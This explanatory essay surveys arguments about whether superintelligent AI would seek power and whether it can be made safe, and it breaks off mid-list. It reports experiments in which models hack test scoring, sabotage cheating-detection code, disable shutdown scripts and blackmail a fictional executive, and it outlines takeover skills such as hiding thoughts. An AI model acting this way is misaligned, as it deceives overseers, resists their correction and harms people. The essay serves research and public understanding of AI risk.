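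The orthogonality thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. It leaves open which goals are likely, and Bostrom noted that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence any particular goal would be easy. AI companies train their models on human writing and reward them for being helpful, so they are not choosing goals at random. But the thesis does imply that intelligence alone would not guarantee that a machine is kind.

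### Instrumental goals

An *instrumental goal* is something an agent seeks because it helps with another goal. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that very different agents would share many of these. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives his example of a robot whose only aim is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. The robot would win no games while switched off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off. It also has a reason to acquire more computing power, which would help it win. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives" and expected agents to act on them unless their design opposed them.

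Bostrom listed five goals of this kind: staying in operation, keeping one's current final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. The second goal is the least obvious. An agent that wants paperclips will expect fewer paperclips if someone changes it to want staples, so it has a reason to resist the change.

A modest goal doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Suppose an AI's goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep using more resources to check the count. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but the AI has no reason to stop if using resources has no downside for it and it has no better use for them.

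Bostrom also gave exceptions. An agent might change its own goals to make a promise believable, or might not seek more intelligence if it had good advisers. An agent with equally powerful rivals may find that expansion takes more resources than it is worth. He thought the case for unlimited expansion was clearest for a superintelligence with no serious competitors.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

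*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) states part of this argument mathematically. It uses Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds with a finite number of states. The agent's action at each step determines which state comes next, sometimes partly by chance. A reward function gives every state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible.

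Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors. The left door leads to shutdown, a state it can never leave. The right door leads to three other states, and the agent can pick one and stay there. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four states. Shutdown has the highest reward in six of them, and a state behind the right door has it in the other 18, so going right is optimal for three-quarters of the assignments.

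Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions. If each reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, an agent that goes through the left door can expect ½, while one that goes right and can choose the best of three rewards can expect ¾. Going right therefore gives the agent more power, and it is also the better choice for most reward functions.

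The general theorem holds even when rewards are not random, provided that the long-run outcomes available in one direction include a copy of those available in the other, as the three states include a copy of the one. If a reward function makes the smaller set better, swapping the rewards of the matching states produces one that makes the larger set better. So at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller. Since an agent cannot leave shutdown, shutdown is usually the smaller set, and agents that maximise their long-run average reward will tend to avoid it.

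The proof assumes that the world is finite, that the agent can see all of it, and that its policy is optimal. These are strong assumptions, because real systems see only part of their surroundings and training rarely produces an optimal policy. "Most" reward functions also means most rearrangements of a reward function, with each counted equally, although developers try hard to choose good ones. Turner and colleagues point out these limits and say they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power.

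Even in these simplified worlds, seeking power can be a waste of time. In one example, one path leads to a state with a power of ¾ and another to a state with a power of ⅔. The path to less power is optimal twice as often, because the path to more power is a detour.

### From useful to catastrophic

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), thinks the argument moves too quickly from what would be useful to an agent to what it would actually do. He separates three claims: (1) power would help agents with many different goals, (2) many agents would therefore pursue power, and (3) they would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humans would permanently lose control of their future. Only the third leads to catastrophe, and most of the usual arguments support only the first.

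Thorstad gives the example of money, which would help with many of his goals. But he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. To show that an AI would disempower humanity, one has to show that it would care so little about the consequences that it would seek power anyway.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partly defends the idea that they will. Tarsney compares options by the outcomes they leave within reach. An option that leaves open everything another does, and more, is at least as good for any goal. But most real choices are not like that. A job in a bank and a job in a laboratory lead to different outcomes, and nobody can say which gives more power without knowing what the person wants. Tarsney concludes that the appeal of power is often little help in predicting what an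 agent will do.

The exception is an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, since it could then bring about almost any outcome it wanted. A superintelligence might be in that position. Few people ever are, so ordinary human restraint is not much of a guide to how such an agent would behave.

This does not answer Thorstad's bank example. He holds back because of his other values, and an AI that shared them would hold back too. The argument therefore depends on whether training can give an AI those values.

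### Whether training installs the intended goals

One of two well-known ways training can go wrong is *reward misspecification*, in which developers reward something that is not quite what they want. In an example Thorstad describes, a team wanted a robot hand to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's top face. The system tipped the red brick onto its end instead. Another agent was supposed to keep tomatoes watered and lost points for each dry tomato it could see, so it learned to block its view by putting a bucket over its head.

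In *goal misgeneralisation*, the reward is right but the system learns the wrong goal from it. One team trained an agent to open chests with keys in a game where keys were scarce. In a new version with plenty of keys, it went on collecting keys and ignored the chests. Collecting keys and opening chests had earned the same rewards during training, so the team could not have told from the rewards which goal the agent had learned.

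Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who run an AI safety organisation in Berkeley, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that engineers grow modern AI rather than design it. They say a training program adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody knows what goals those numbers produce. They mainly compare this to evolution, which "trained" humans to spread their genes. Humans ended up liking sweet food and sex, and then invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. Someone who knew only what evolution selected for would not have predicted either invention.

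Yudkowsky and Soares think that what a superintelligence came to want might be only loosely related to its training, much as artificial sweeteners are to the fruit humans evolved to like. It would be unlikely to satisfy those wants by keeping humans healthy and free. Developers also could not learn from their mistakes in the usual way, because the first failure of a system able to take over might leave them no chance to try again. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die, and they want governments to ban its development.

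The comparison with evolution is imperfect because evolution had no way to check what early humans wanted and correct it. Developers can test a model, retrain it and test it again, and they train it directly on descriptions of what people value. This should match the model's goals to the developers' intentions more closely than evolution matched human desires to reproductive success. The advantage shrinks if a model behaves well only during tests, because the tests would then not reveal the behaviour that needs correcting.

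Thorstad objects that the standard examples come from very simple systems. A language model can recognise that collecting keys and ignoring chests is a mistake. He also tested Stuart Russell's thought experiment in which a machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, a model he describes as far from the best, whether it would do this, and it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

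That is good evidence that language models understand what people mean. But the third premise is about what they do, and a model can understand what people mean without acting on it. In Epoch AI's research test, for example, some models exaggerated their results even though they understood that doing so was misleading.

### Experiments on trained models

Cheating of this kind is the best-documented failure of training. In June 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had exploited flaws in the scoring on about 30% of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks. When asked to make a program faster, for example, it found the correct answer in the scoring program's memory and returned that. On a larger set of mainly software tasks the rate was under 1%, perhaps because o3 usually couldn't see how METR would score it. METR then asked o3 ten times whether cheating like this was what the user wanted,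 and it answered no every time. GPT-5.6 Sol was still cheating on METR's tests a year later.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether learning to cheat leads a model to worse behavior. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When they asked it to help write code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

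When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated but mostly did not go on to other misbehaviour. It is reassuring that such a small change to the instructions prevented most of the damage, but also a little alarming that a single sentence could make so much difference to a model's character.

Other experiments test the second premise more directly. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI abilities, gave 13 models a series of easy mathematics problems. Partway through, each model found a notice that its computer would shut down when it asked for the next problem. The model could read and change the shutdown script. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) reports that, in more than 100,000 trials, several models sometimes disabled the script to finish the problems.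 One did so in up to 97% of trials, even though it had been instructed not to interfere.

Two researchers at Google DeepMind, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, thought the models were confused rather than attached to staying on, because they had been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and could not do both. When the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly that allowing the shutdown mattered more, it stopped resisting. Palisade also found that the wording made a large difference, but a model that allows shutdown only when the instructions are worded exactly right is not very reassuring.

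The explanation matters less to the pessimistic argument than it may seem. Omohundro's chess robot resists being turned off because it has games to win, not because it fears death, and the models in Palisade's experiment were doing something close to this. The experiment doesn't show that a model has any goal beyond finishing its task, or that it would go to much trouble to stay on.

The most widely reported experiment is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues, 2025). A model managed email at a fictional company and learned from the messages that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Lynch and colleagues tested models from several companies. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of trials.

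The scenario left few other ways to avoid replacement, and real inboxes seldom contain secrets so useful for blackmail. Models may also have recognised a familiar kind of story. In a version where Claude Opus 4 stated whether it thought the situation was real, it blackmailed the executive 55% of the time when it said the situation was real and 7% of the time when it said it was a test. This may mean that the model behaves worse when it believes the stakes are real, in which case safety tests would understate the risk, but the model was choosing what to say as well as what to do, so its statements may not have reflected a settled belief.

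Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute criticise research on AI "scheming" in *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025). They compare it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers wanted the animals to talk, relied on striking anecdotes and often lacked proper controls. Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in the AI studies, and say these also describe outputs with words like "wants" and "pretends", which assume what the studies should prove.

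The criticism applies much better to the blackmail case than to the cheating. METR did not set out to tempt o3 into cheating, and the cheating spoiled measurements that METR wanted to make. The evidence by late 2026 therefore solidly supports a limited form of the third premise, that companies have not managed to train models that reliably do what people intend. But a model that fakes a test result is very different from one that would accept the end of humanity in order to succeed, and Thorstad is right that nobody has observed a model of the latter kind.

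### Gorillas and the balance of power

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, illustrates the last premise with what he calls the gorilla problem. Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas gave rise to the line that led to humans. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people decide.

People did not need superior strength or ill will to gain this control, and a superintelligence would not need either. Farmers and miners who clear a forest usually have nothing against the gorillas in it. Mountain gorillas have recovered from a few hundred in the 1980s to a little over 1,000, but only because people chose to protect them.

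Russell's comparison with gorillas fails in another respect, because gorillas did not design humans. They did not choose what humans would want, test early humans for dangerous tendencies or have a way to switch them off. AI developers can do all three, and can also decide not to build a superintelligence. Humans can also see the problem coming, which gorillas could not. These are real advantages, but each has to work before the machine becomes much more capable than its makers. The comparison is a good argument that the weaker party should not rely on the stronger one's indifference, but it does not show that the makers will choose a superintelligence's goals badly.

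According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the AI Security Institute, thinks a superintelligence could kill everyone with four skills: hacking, to move between computer systems; persuasion, to get people to act for it; hiding its thoughts; and planning and coordinating with other AI agents. Irving adds that AI companies deliberately train for very similar skills.

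According to Patel, Paul Christiano also thinks that an AI trained entirely inside a data centre could become so capable that humans would have very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. This conflicts with the view that superintelligence needs years of experience in laboratories and businesses. An AI might be a poor surgeon and still be good enough at hacking and strategy to take control.

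### Intelligence and power

Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, reject this premise in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think AI will matter about as much as electricity or the internet, and that people will stay in charge of it as they did of those. They distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. A lone person with no tools would lose a fight with a gorilla, and human brains have barely changed in tens of thousands of years, but tools and institutions have made humans vastly more powerful.

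Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a clever AI would have only as much power as people gave it, and that people would have AI tools of their own. Companies would also have commercial reasons to be careful. They think an AI that misread its instructions badly enough to turn the world into paperclips would have failed at smaller jobs first, so nobody would have put it in charge of anything important. They also doubt that more intelligence would help much with some of the skills a takeover needs. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

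The point about smaller jobs is persuasive if people can see the failures. But when a model cheats, its failure looks like success, so it is harder to know which systems deserve trust. The leading companies have also given AI a lot of responsibility, including most of their coding, despite its known faults. And an AI would not need to persuade everyone; it might need to find only a few people willing to help among eight billion.

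An AI can also take power that nobody gives it. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Christiano as saying in an interview that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to steal most of their work on algorithms. If amateurs can do that, a superintelligence probably could too.

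Much of the disagreement is about speed. If AI improves over decades, companies and governments will have time to find its faults, strengthen their defences and withdraw systems that misbehave, as they have with other technologies. If years of progress take months inside one company, most of the safeguards that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on will not be ready. METR's finding that Anthropic roughly doubled its pace weakens their case somewhat, but a doubling is far less than the speed-up needed to fit years of progress into months.

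### Whether it would want to dominate

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that people wrongly imagine AI to be like themselves. Humans compete for status because they evolved in groups where status helped them survive and have children. Intelligence alone doesn't produce this drive, they argue, so a machine that never evolved need not have it.

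Bostrom would agree with most of this. He too warned against giving machines human passions, and disliked the word "drive" for that reason. Few people have a drive to fill in a tax return, but most do it because not doing so would get in the way of other things they want. His argument needs only an agent that plans towards a goal. Turner and colleagues cite LeCun and Zador's article and make the same reply. In their theorem, agents with no human instincts tend to avoid shutdown because of how their options are arranged.

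LeCun has a better answer to this than his remarks about evolution. He says engineers would have to be foolish to give a very powerful machine a single crude goal with no safeguards, and that they would add rules and correct its behaviour as problems appeared. This is reasonable if engineers can choose a machine's goals and notice the problems in time, which is what the third premise is about. LeCun's reassurance is also weaker for language models than for the machines he had in mind, because language models learn from the writing of humans, who do compete for status.

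### Cheaper options than elimination

A superintelligence that wanted power might still have no reason to kill anyone. People build fences to keep out dangerous animals and don't usually try to exterminate them. A machine much cleverer than people could presumably find gentler ways to stop them interfering, such as disabling their weapons. It would also have little need for the Earth, since the rest of the solar system has far more energy and material.

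Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. A superintelligence could collect all the rest and give up almost nothing by leaving Earth's share alone.

Yudkowsky replied in a 2024 essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He compared the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth to $77 of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's fortune, then about $170 billion. Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who would like it, and Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence that didn't value humans at all would likewise not give up even a little sunlight for them. Yudkowsky and Soares also think humans would be a threat worth removing, since people who had built one superintelligence could build another that competed with it.

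A superintelligence could remove the threat of rivals by disabling people's chips, without killing anyone, so that threat does not make extinction inevitable. The early stages may be more dangerous than the later ones, because a superintelligence would begin on Earth, where the power stations and factories are, and might use them heavily before it could build anything elsewhere. People could die from waste heat or lost farmland even if the machine never intended to harm them, much as gorillas lose their forest to humans who mean them no harm.

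How likely a superintelligence is to leave room for humans depends on whether it values human lives even slightly, and on whether people have anything to offer it in exchange. Even if everyone survived in confinement, that would not be coexistence in the more demanding sense.

### Estimates of the risk

Several prominent researchers put numbers on the danger in autumn 2026. The estimates are hard to compare, because they cover different events and periods.

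| Who | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving, October 2026 | Death of everyone because of smarter-than-human AI | "about a 50% chance we all die" |
| Alex Turner, October 2026 | AI killing humanity within ten years | One in three |
| Paul Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover within three years, if AI develops as fast as possible | "something like a coin flip" |
| The same | AI takeover within one year | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
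| AI researchers, 2023 survey | "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | Median 5% or 10%, depending on the question |

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) says his 50% reflects several basic disputes about AI that he does not expect anyone to settle in time, and he does not claim it is precise. He thinks what people do in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome. Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorem, gave his figure at a summit in October, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026). He said the outcome depends on what people do next and called for companies to slow their largest training runs.

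Christiano defines an AI takeover, as reported in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals of their own and "call the shots", and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. A takeover in this sense is not the same as extinction, but Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during or soon after one. He thinks that even if they didn't, it would end human self-determination.

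He told Patel that no single current approach has better than even odds of controlling a superintelligence. Constantin reports that he put the risk of takeover within the year at "significantly more than" 10% if developers race ahead without precautions. He gives superintelligence a one in three chance of arriving in that time. If a takeover requires superintelligence, his figures imply a more than 30% chance of takeover once it exists (10% divided by one third).

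In its survey, AI Impacts asked some researchers for the probability of human extinction or disempowerment from any advance in AI, and the median answer was 5%. It asked others about the same outcome caused specifically by losing control of AI, and the median was 10%. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, so the difference reflects how people respond to the wording of the questions more than the risk from AI. The answers are three years old, but they come from a broad group, whereas people who publicly announce their own estimates are usually among the most worried.

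Joseph Carlsmith tried to build an estimate from its parts in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considered six claims about the years up to 2070, each assuming that the earlier ones were true:

| Claim | Chance |
|---|---|
| Building powerful AI that plans and acts becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Building it with the right goals is much harder than building a flawed but attractive version | 40% |
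| Some of the flawed systems seek power over humans in damaging ways | 65% |
| This grows until humanity as a whole loses power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. The method shows where people disagree, but small changes in the probabilities can change the answer a lot. Someone who gave each claim 80% would get 26%, while 90% for each would give 53%. Soares has complained that splitting an argument into many steps makes its conclusion look unlikely, because people are reluctant to give any single step a probability close to 100%. It is also easy to overestimate the risk, because a vivid story about a takeover can hide how many things have to happen first.

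Some people take the danger seriously without putting a probability on it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers says he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he doesn't know how worried he should be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) points out that cutting the chance of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives on average.

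The economist Jakub Growiec has described transformative AI as a filter, after which civilisation either grows much faster or disappears. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), he and Klaus Prettner compared scenarios of growth and extinction following an AI takeover, and found that it would be worth paying to reduce the risk of extinction even if that risk were low.

A calculation with made-up numbers shows why. Suppose a person values life at today's standard of living at 6 units and death at 0, and each tenfold rise in income adds 2.3 units. The person should accept a risk p of dying in exchange for ten times the income only if (1 − p) × 8.3 is more than 6, which means a risk below about 28%. A hundredfold rise adds 4.6 units and raises the limit to about 43%. On these assumptions, even a hundredfold rise would not justify Irving's 50% risk. A tenfold rise would justify Christiano's one-year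 figure of 10%, but only for someone who gave no weight to future generations and expected to receive a share of the money.

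## Whether a superintelligence could be made to care about humans

The case for pessimism depends heavily on the assumption that training will go wrong. If developers could give a superintelligence the right values, or make it willing to accept correction, its power would be much less dangerous. Stuart Russell proposes building machines that are unsure what people want. Geoffrey Hinton would give AI systems something like a mother's concern for her child. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton for work on neural networks, would build very capable machines with no goals of their own. Anthropic trains its models on a written description of good character.

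| Proposal | Why people would be safe | What has to go right |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about preferences (Russell) | The machine treats a human's objection as a sign that it is mistaken | The machine doubts itself when it should, and people judge well enough to be worth consulting |
| Maternal instincts (Hinton) | The machine cares about people who are weaker than it is | Someone finds out how to create the care, and it lasts |
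| Scientist AI (Bengio) | The machine answers questions and wants nothing | It never acquires goals, and nobody turns it into an agent |
| Written character (Anthropic) | The machine acts on values its developers described | The values hold in situations unlike any in training |

### The off-switch game

In *Human Compatible*, Russell proposes that a machine's only aim should be to satisfy human preferences. The machine should start out unsure what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do. Russell hopes this uncertainty will remove a machine's usual reason for resisting shutdown, which is that it can't achieve its goal once it is switched off.

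*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) puts the idea into mathematical form. A robot is considering an action that might be good or bad for a human. It can act without asking the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) classes this as a game of incomplete information, because the human knows what the action is worth and the robot can only assign probabilities.

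Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −10.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a human who always judges correctly is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human stops the action whenever it would do harm.

The robot does best by leaving its off switch alone, because it is trying to do what is good for the human and can learn something about that from the human's decision. It doesn't need a built-in instinct to obey. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks its action could be either good or bad for the human.

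Real people make mistakes. If the human errs at a rate e, they allow a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e, which simplifies to 6 − 10e. With an error rate of 10%, deferring is worth 5, compared with 2 for acting at once. At 40%, both are worth 2. Above 40%, the robot does better by disabling the switch.

The robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts is also 40%, which follows from the payoffs. If p is the robot's confidence that the action is good and e is the chance that the human misjudges it, acting is worth 20p − 10 and deferring is worth 10(p − e). Deferring beats acting only when e is less than 1 − p, which means the human is less likely to misjudge the action than the robot is.

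| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a human who errs 5% of the time | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5.5 | Defer |
| 90% | 8 | 8.5 | Defer |
| 95% | 9 | 9 | Equal |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.4 | Act |

A superintelligence would presumably judge most actions much better than people do, so by this reasoning it would usually act without their approval. That is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. If the machine's 99% confidence is justified, people get better results when it overrules them, though they lose their say. But if the confidence is misplaced, the off switch fails in the case it was meant for. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Ryan Carey, 2017) makes this second point, showing that a robot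 with a mistaken model of human preferences may ignore an order to shut down.

The calculation is a little unfair to people because it assumes they err equally often whatever is at stake. In the paper's version, the human errs mostly when little is at stake. But a superintelligence might propose actions that no human could evaluate, and the human's decision would then be close to a guess even when the stakes were high.

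Making the robot less sure of itself has drawbacks too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with too little confidence becomes useless, and that this problem gets worse as it has more actions to choose from. They also assumed that the robot can learn what people want only by watching whether they press the switch. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know and then decide for itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly objects that a machine's uncertainty eventually runs out. Once it has learned everything it can from people's behaviour, it gains nothing by asking them.

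A partial answer is that people mind being overruled, and a machine that wanted to satisfy their preferences would count that as a harm. In the last row of the table, acting beats deferring by only 0.4, so the machine would defer if it understood that bypassing the human did at least that much harm in itself. Russell's proposal then depends less on the machine's ignorance and more on whether it has learned how much people value making the final decision.

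### Maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton argued at a conference in August 2025 that trying to keep machines permanently subservient won't work (The Decoder, *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*). He said AI should have a "maternal instinct", so that it would protect people instead of trying to control them (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). Fortune reports that the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother.

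The proposal's advantage over the off-switch game is that it can survive an enormous difference in intelligence, because a mother's care for her baby does not depend on the chance that the baby knows better. It might also be stable, since a machine that cared about people would not want anyone, including itself, to remove that care. That stability would be disastrous if the care were slightly wrong, for example if the machine cared about humans but wrongly believed they were happiest asleep.

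Hinton admitted that he did not know how to build such an instinct into AI. Evolution produced it in mammals over many millions of years, through hormones and the deaths of neglected young, and no AI company has anything comparable. But AI does learn from a great deal of human writing about parents and children. Anthropic argues that its models seem to behave in human-like ways by default, without developers having to work to instil this. Training data may therefore give AI some disposition to care, but it may also give it jealousy, favouritism and the other traits people write about.

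The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who spoke at the same conference, thought Hinton had framed the problem wrongly and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. If a superintelligence cared for humans as a mother cares for a baby, they would give up much of that agency. A mother decides when a baby eats, sleeps and goes outside, which is acceptable largely because the baby will grow up. Humans looked after by a superintelligence might never become independent. They could be safe and happy without much say over their future, so they would not be coexisting in the more demanding sense.

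### A machine that only answers questions

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes avoiding the need for an AI that cares about humans by building a *Scientist AI*, which would try to understand the world without trying to change it. One part would produce theories to explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions, attaching a probability to each answer. Since the system would have no preference about what happens in the world, it would gain nothing by staying switched on or acquiring resources.

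People could use the Scientist AI to plan experiments, to study how to build safer AI, and as a guardrail on agents made by others. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action would cause serious harm. If the operators had set a limit of, say, 0.1% and the estimate was 0.3%, the guardrail would block the action.

A system that only makes predictions could still influence events. A forecast that a candidate will lose an election may discourage the candidate's supporters and so make itself come true, and a system rewarded for accuracy during training might learn to exploit this. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues would ask the Scientist AI for predictions about an imaginary world in which it does not exist or has no effect on anything. They would also use a training objective that has a single best solution, and they expect more computing power to bring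 the system closer to it. Current AI, by contrast, becomes more prone to deception with more computing power, according to their account.

Only the ideal solution has this attractive property. A real neural network only approximates that solution, and somebody has to show that the remaining errors are harmless. People could also easily turn the system into an agent by asking which step would be most likely to make their company rich, carrying out the answer and asking again. The resulting agent would pursue the user's goal.

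Companies have strong commercial reasons to build agents, and as of late 2026 they sell them widely. This makes the guardrail the more practical part of the plan, and Bengio and colleagues propose it partly for a world that builds agents despite the risk. To understand a superintelligent agent's plans well enough to spot the harm in them, the guardrail would need to be roughly as capable as the agent. It would also need a definition of harm, which again raises the question of values that the plan was meant to avoid.

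### Training on a written character

Of the four approaches, only Anthropic's is in everyday use on leading models. The company has written a document, which it calls a constitution, describing what it wants its model Claude to be like. *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026), a podcast episode with Anthropic's head of personality alignment, discusses how the 20,000-word text shapes training, both when the model learns from example answers and when it practises and receives rewards. Anthropic rewrote the constitution in January 2026. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the new version is meant to teach the model how to think as well as what to do.

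No document can cover every situation, so the method works only if the training *generalises*, or carries over to situations it didn't include. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) explains why this is especially hard for a superintelligence. Developers can test a model in situations where misbehaving would achieve little, but they can't safely test it where it has a real chance of taking power. They therefore have to study how models generalise between safe situations until they can predict what will happen in a dangerous one. They also have to be sure that the model isn't behaving well only because it detects that it is being watched.

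The most encouraging results come from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which follows up Anthropic's earlier finding that its models would blackmail a fictional executive. The study used older models whose main training ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so they could not have read about it.

Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted a temptation much like those in their tests. The three tests gave the model chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Its average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. They then used examples in which the AI also discussed its values and reasons, and the rate fell to about 3%. Nearly three times as much of this training brought it down to about 1%.

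The team then got the same improvement from a set of examples one twenty-eighth the size of the largest set of temptations. In these examples, a person faced the ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice, so the AI never had to resist temptation itself. The resulting model also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the team left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, misbehaviour went back up to 19%.

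In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on invented stories of AIs behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not written to be about blackmail and many dealt with ordinary difficult conversations. They think the original models had treated the blackmail scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in fiction often do, in which case training on stories of better-behaved AIs would help.

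This is evidence that developers can teach something broader than a list of forbidden acts, but also that the teaching can be shallow. Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if its good conduct belonged to a role it was playing. Even after training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what "Claude" thinks and what "you" think. Models trained directly on cases like the test improved on the test but not much elsewhere. Such training makes a problem harder to detect without removing it.

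OpenAI had less success with a similar method. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on documents that portray AI as either well or badly behaved. The effects tended to disappear once the model learned to reason through problems, and they did not carry over to more realistic tests. Kutasov and colleagues' improvements survived further training, but the tasks in that training were meant to make the model harmless. Training for ability may do much more damage to a model's character. The two teams also used different documents, so it is too early to say which result is typical.

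By December, Anthropic's researchers sounded more cautious. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the team that studies the inner workings of the company's models, says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. It gives no failure rate, so this can't be compared with Kutasov's percentages. But the team spends much of its time investigating incidents involving real people and systems, which are more relevant than scenarios about fictional executives. The post also warns that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so developers will find it harder to tell whether a model has good values or only behaves as if it does.

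AI may help improve the methods. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports that AI agents invented ways to reduce ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. These methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But all ten faults already had public tests, and an agent can improve a test score without knowing what good values are. Nobody has a test for whether a superintelligence would be kind when it no longer needed anyone.

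Researchers disagree about how well aligned today's models are. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as a memo for Anthropic staff, evhub (2025) calls most of them "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about later ones. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* criticises models for playing down problems and overstating what they have done. Whichever view is right, *Returning to ARC*, an essay on alignment research, points out that even people who are optimistic about monitoring AI and changing its training expect these methods to fail once people can't recognise malicious behaviour even after someone has pointed it out. That may happen before AI is broadly superhuman.

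### Whether control is impossible

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks that better methods will not help, because nobody can fully control a superintelligence. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he imagines a passenger telling a self-driving car to stop, and describes four ways it could respond:

- Under *explicit* control, it stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
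- Under *implicit* control, it stops at the first safe place.
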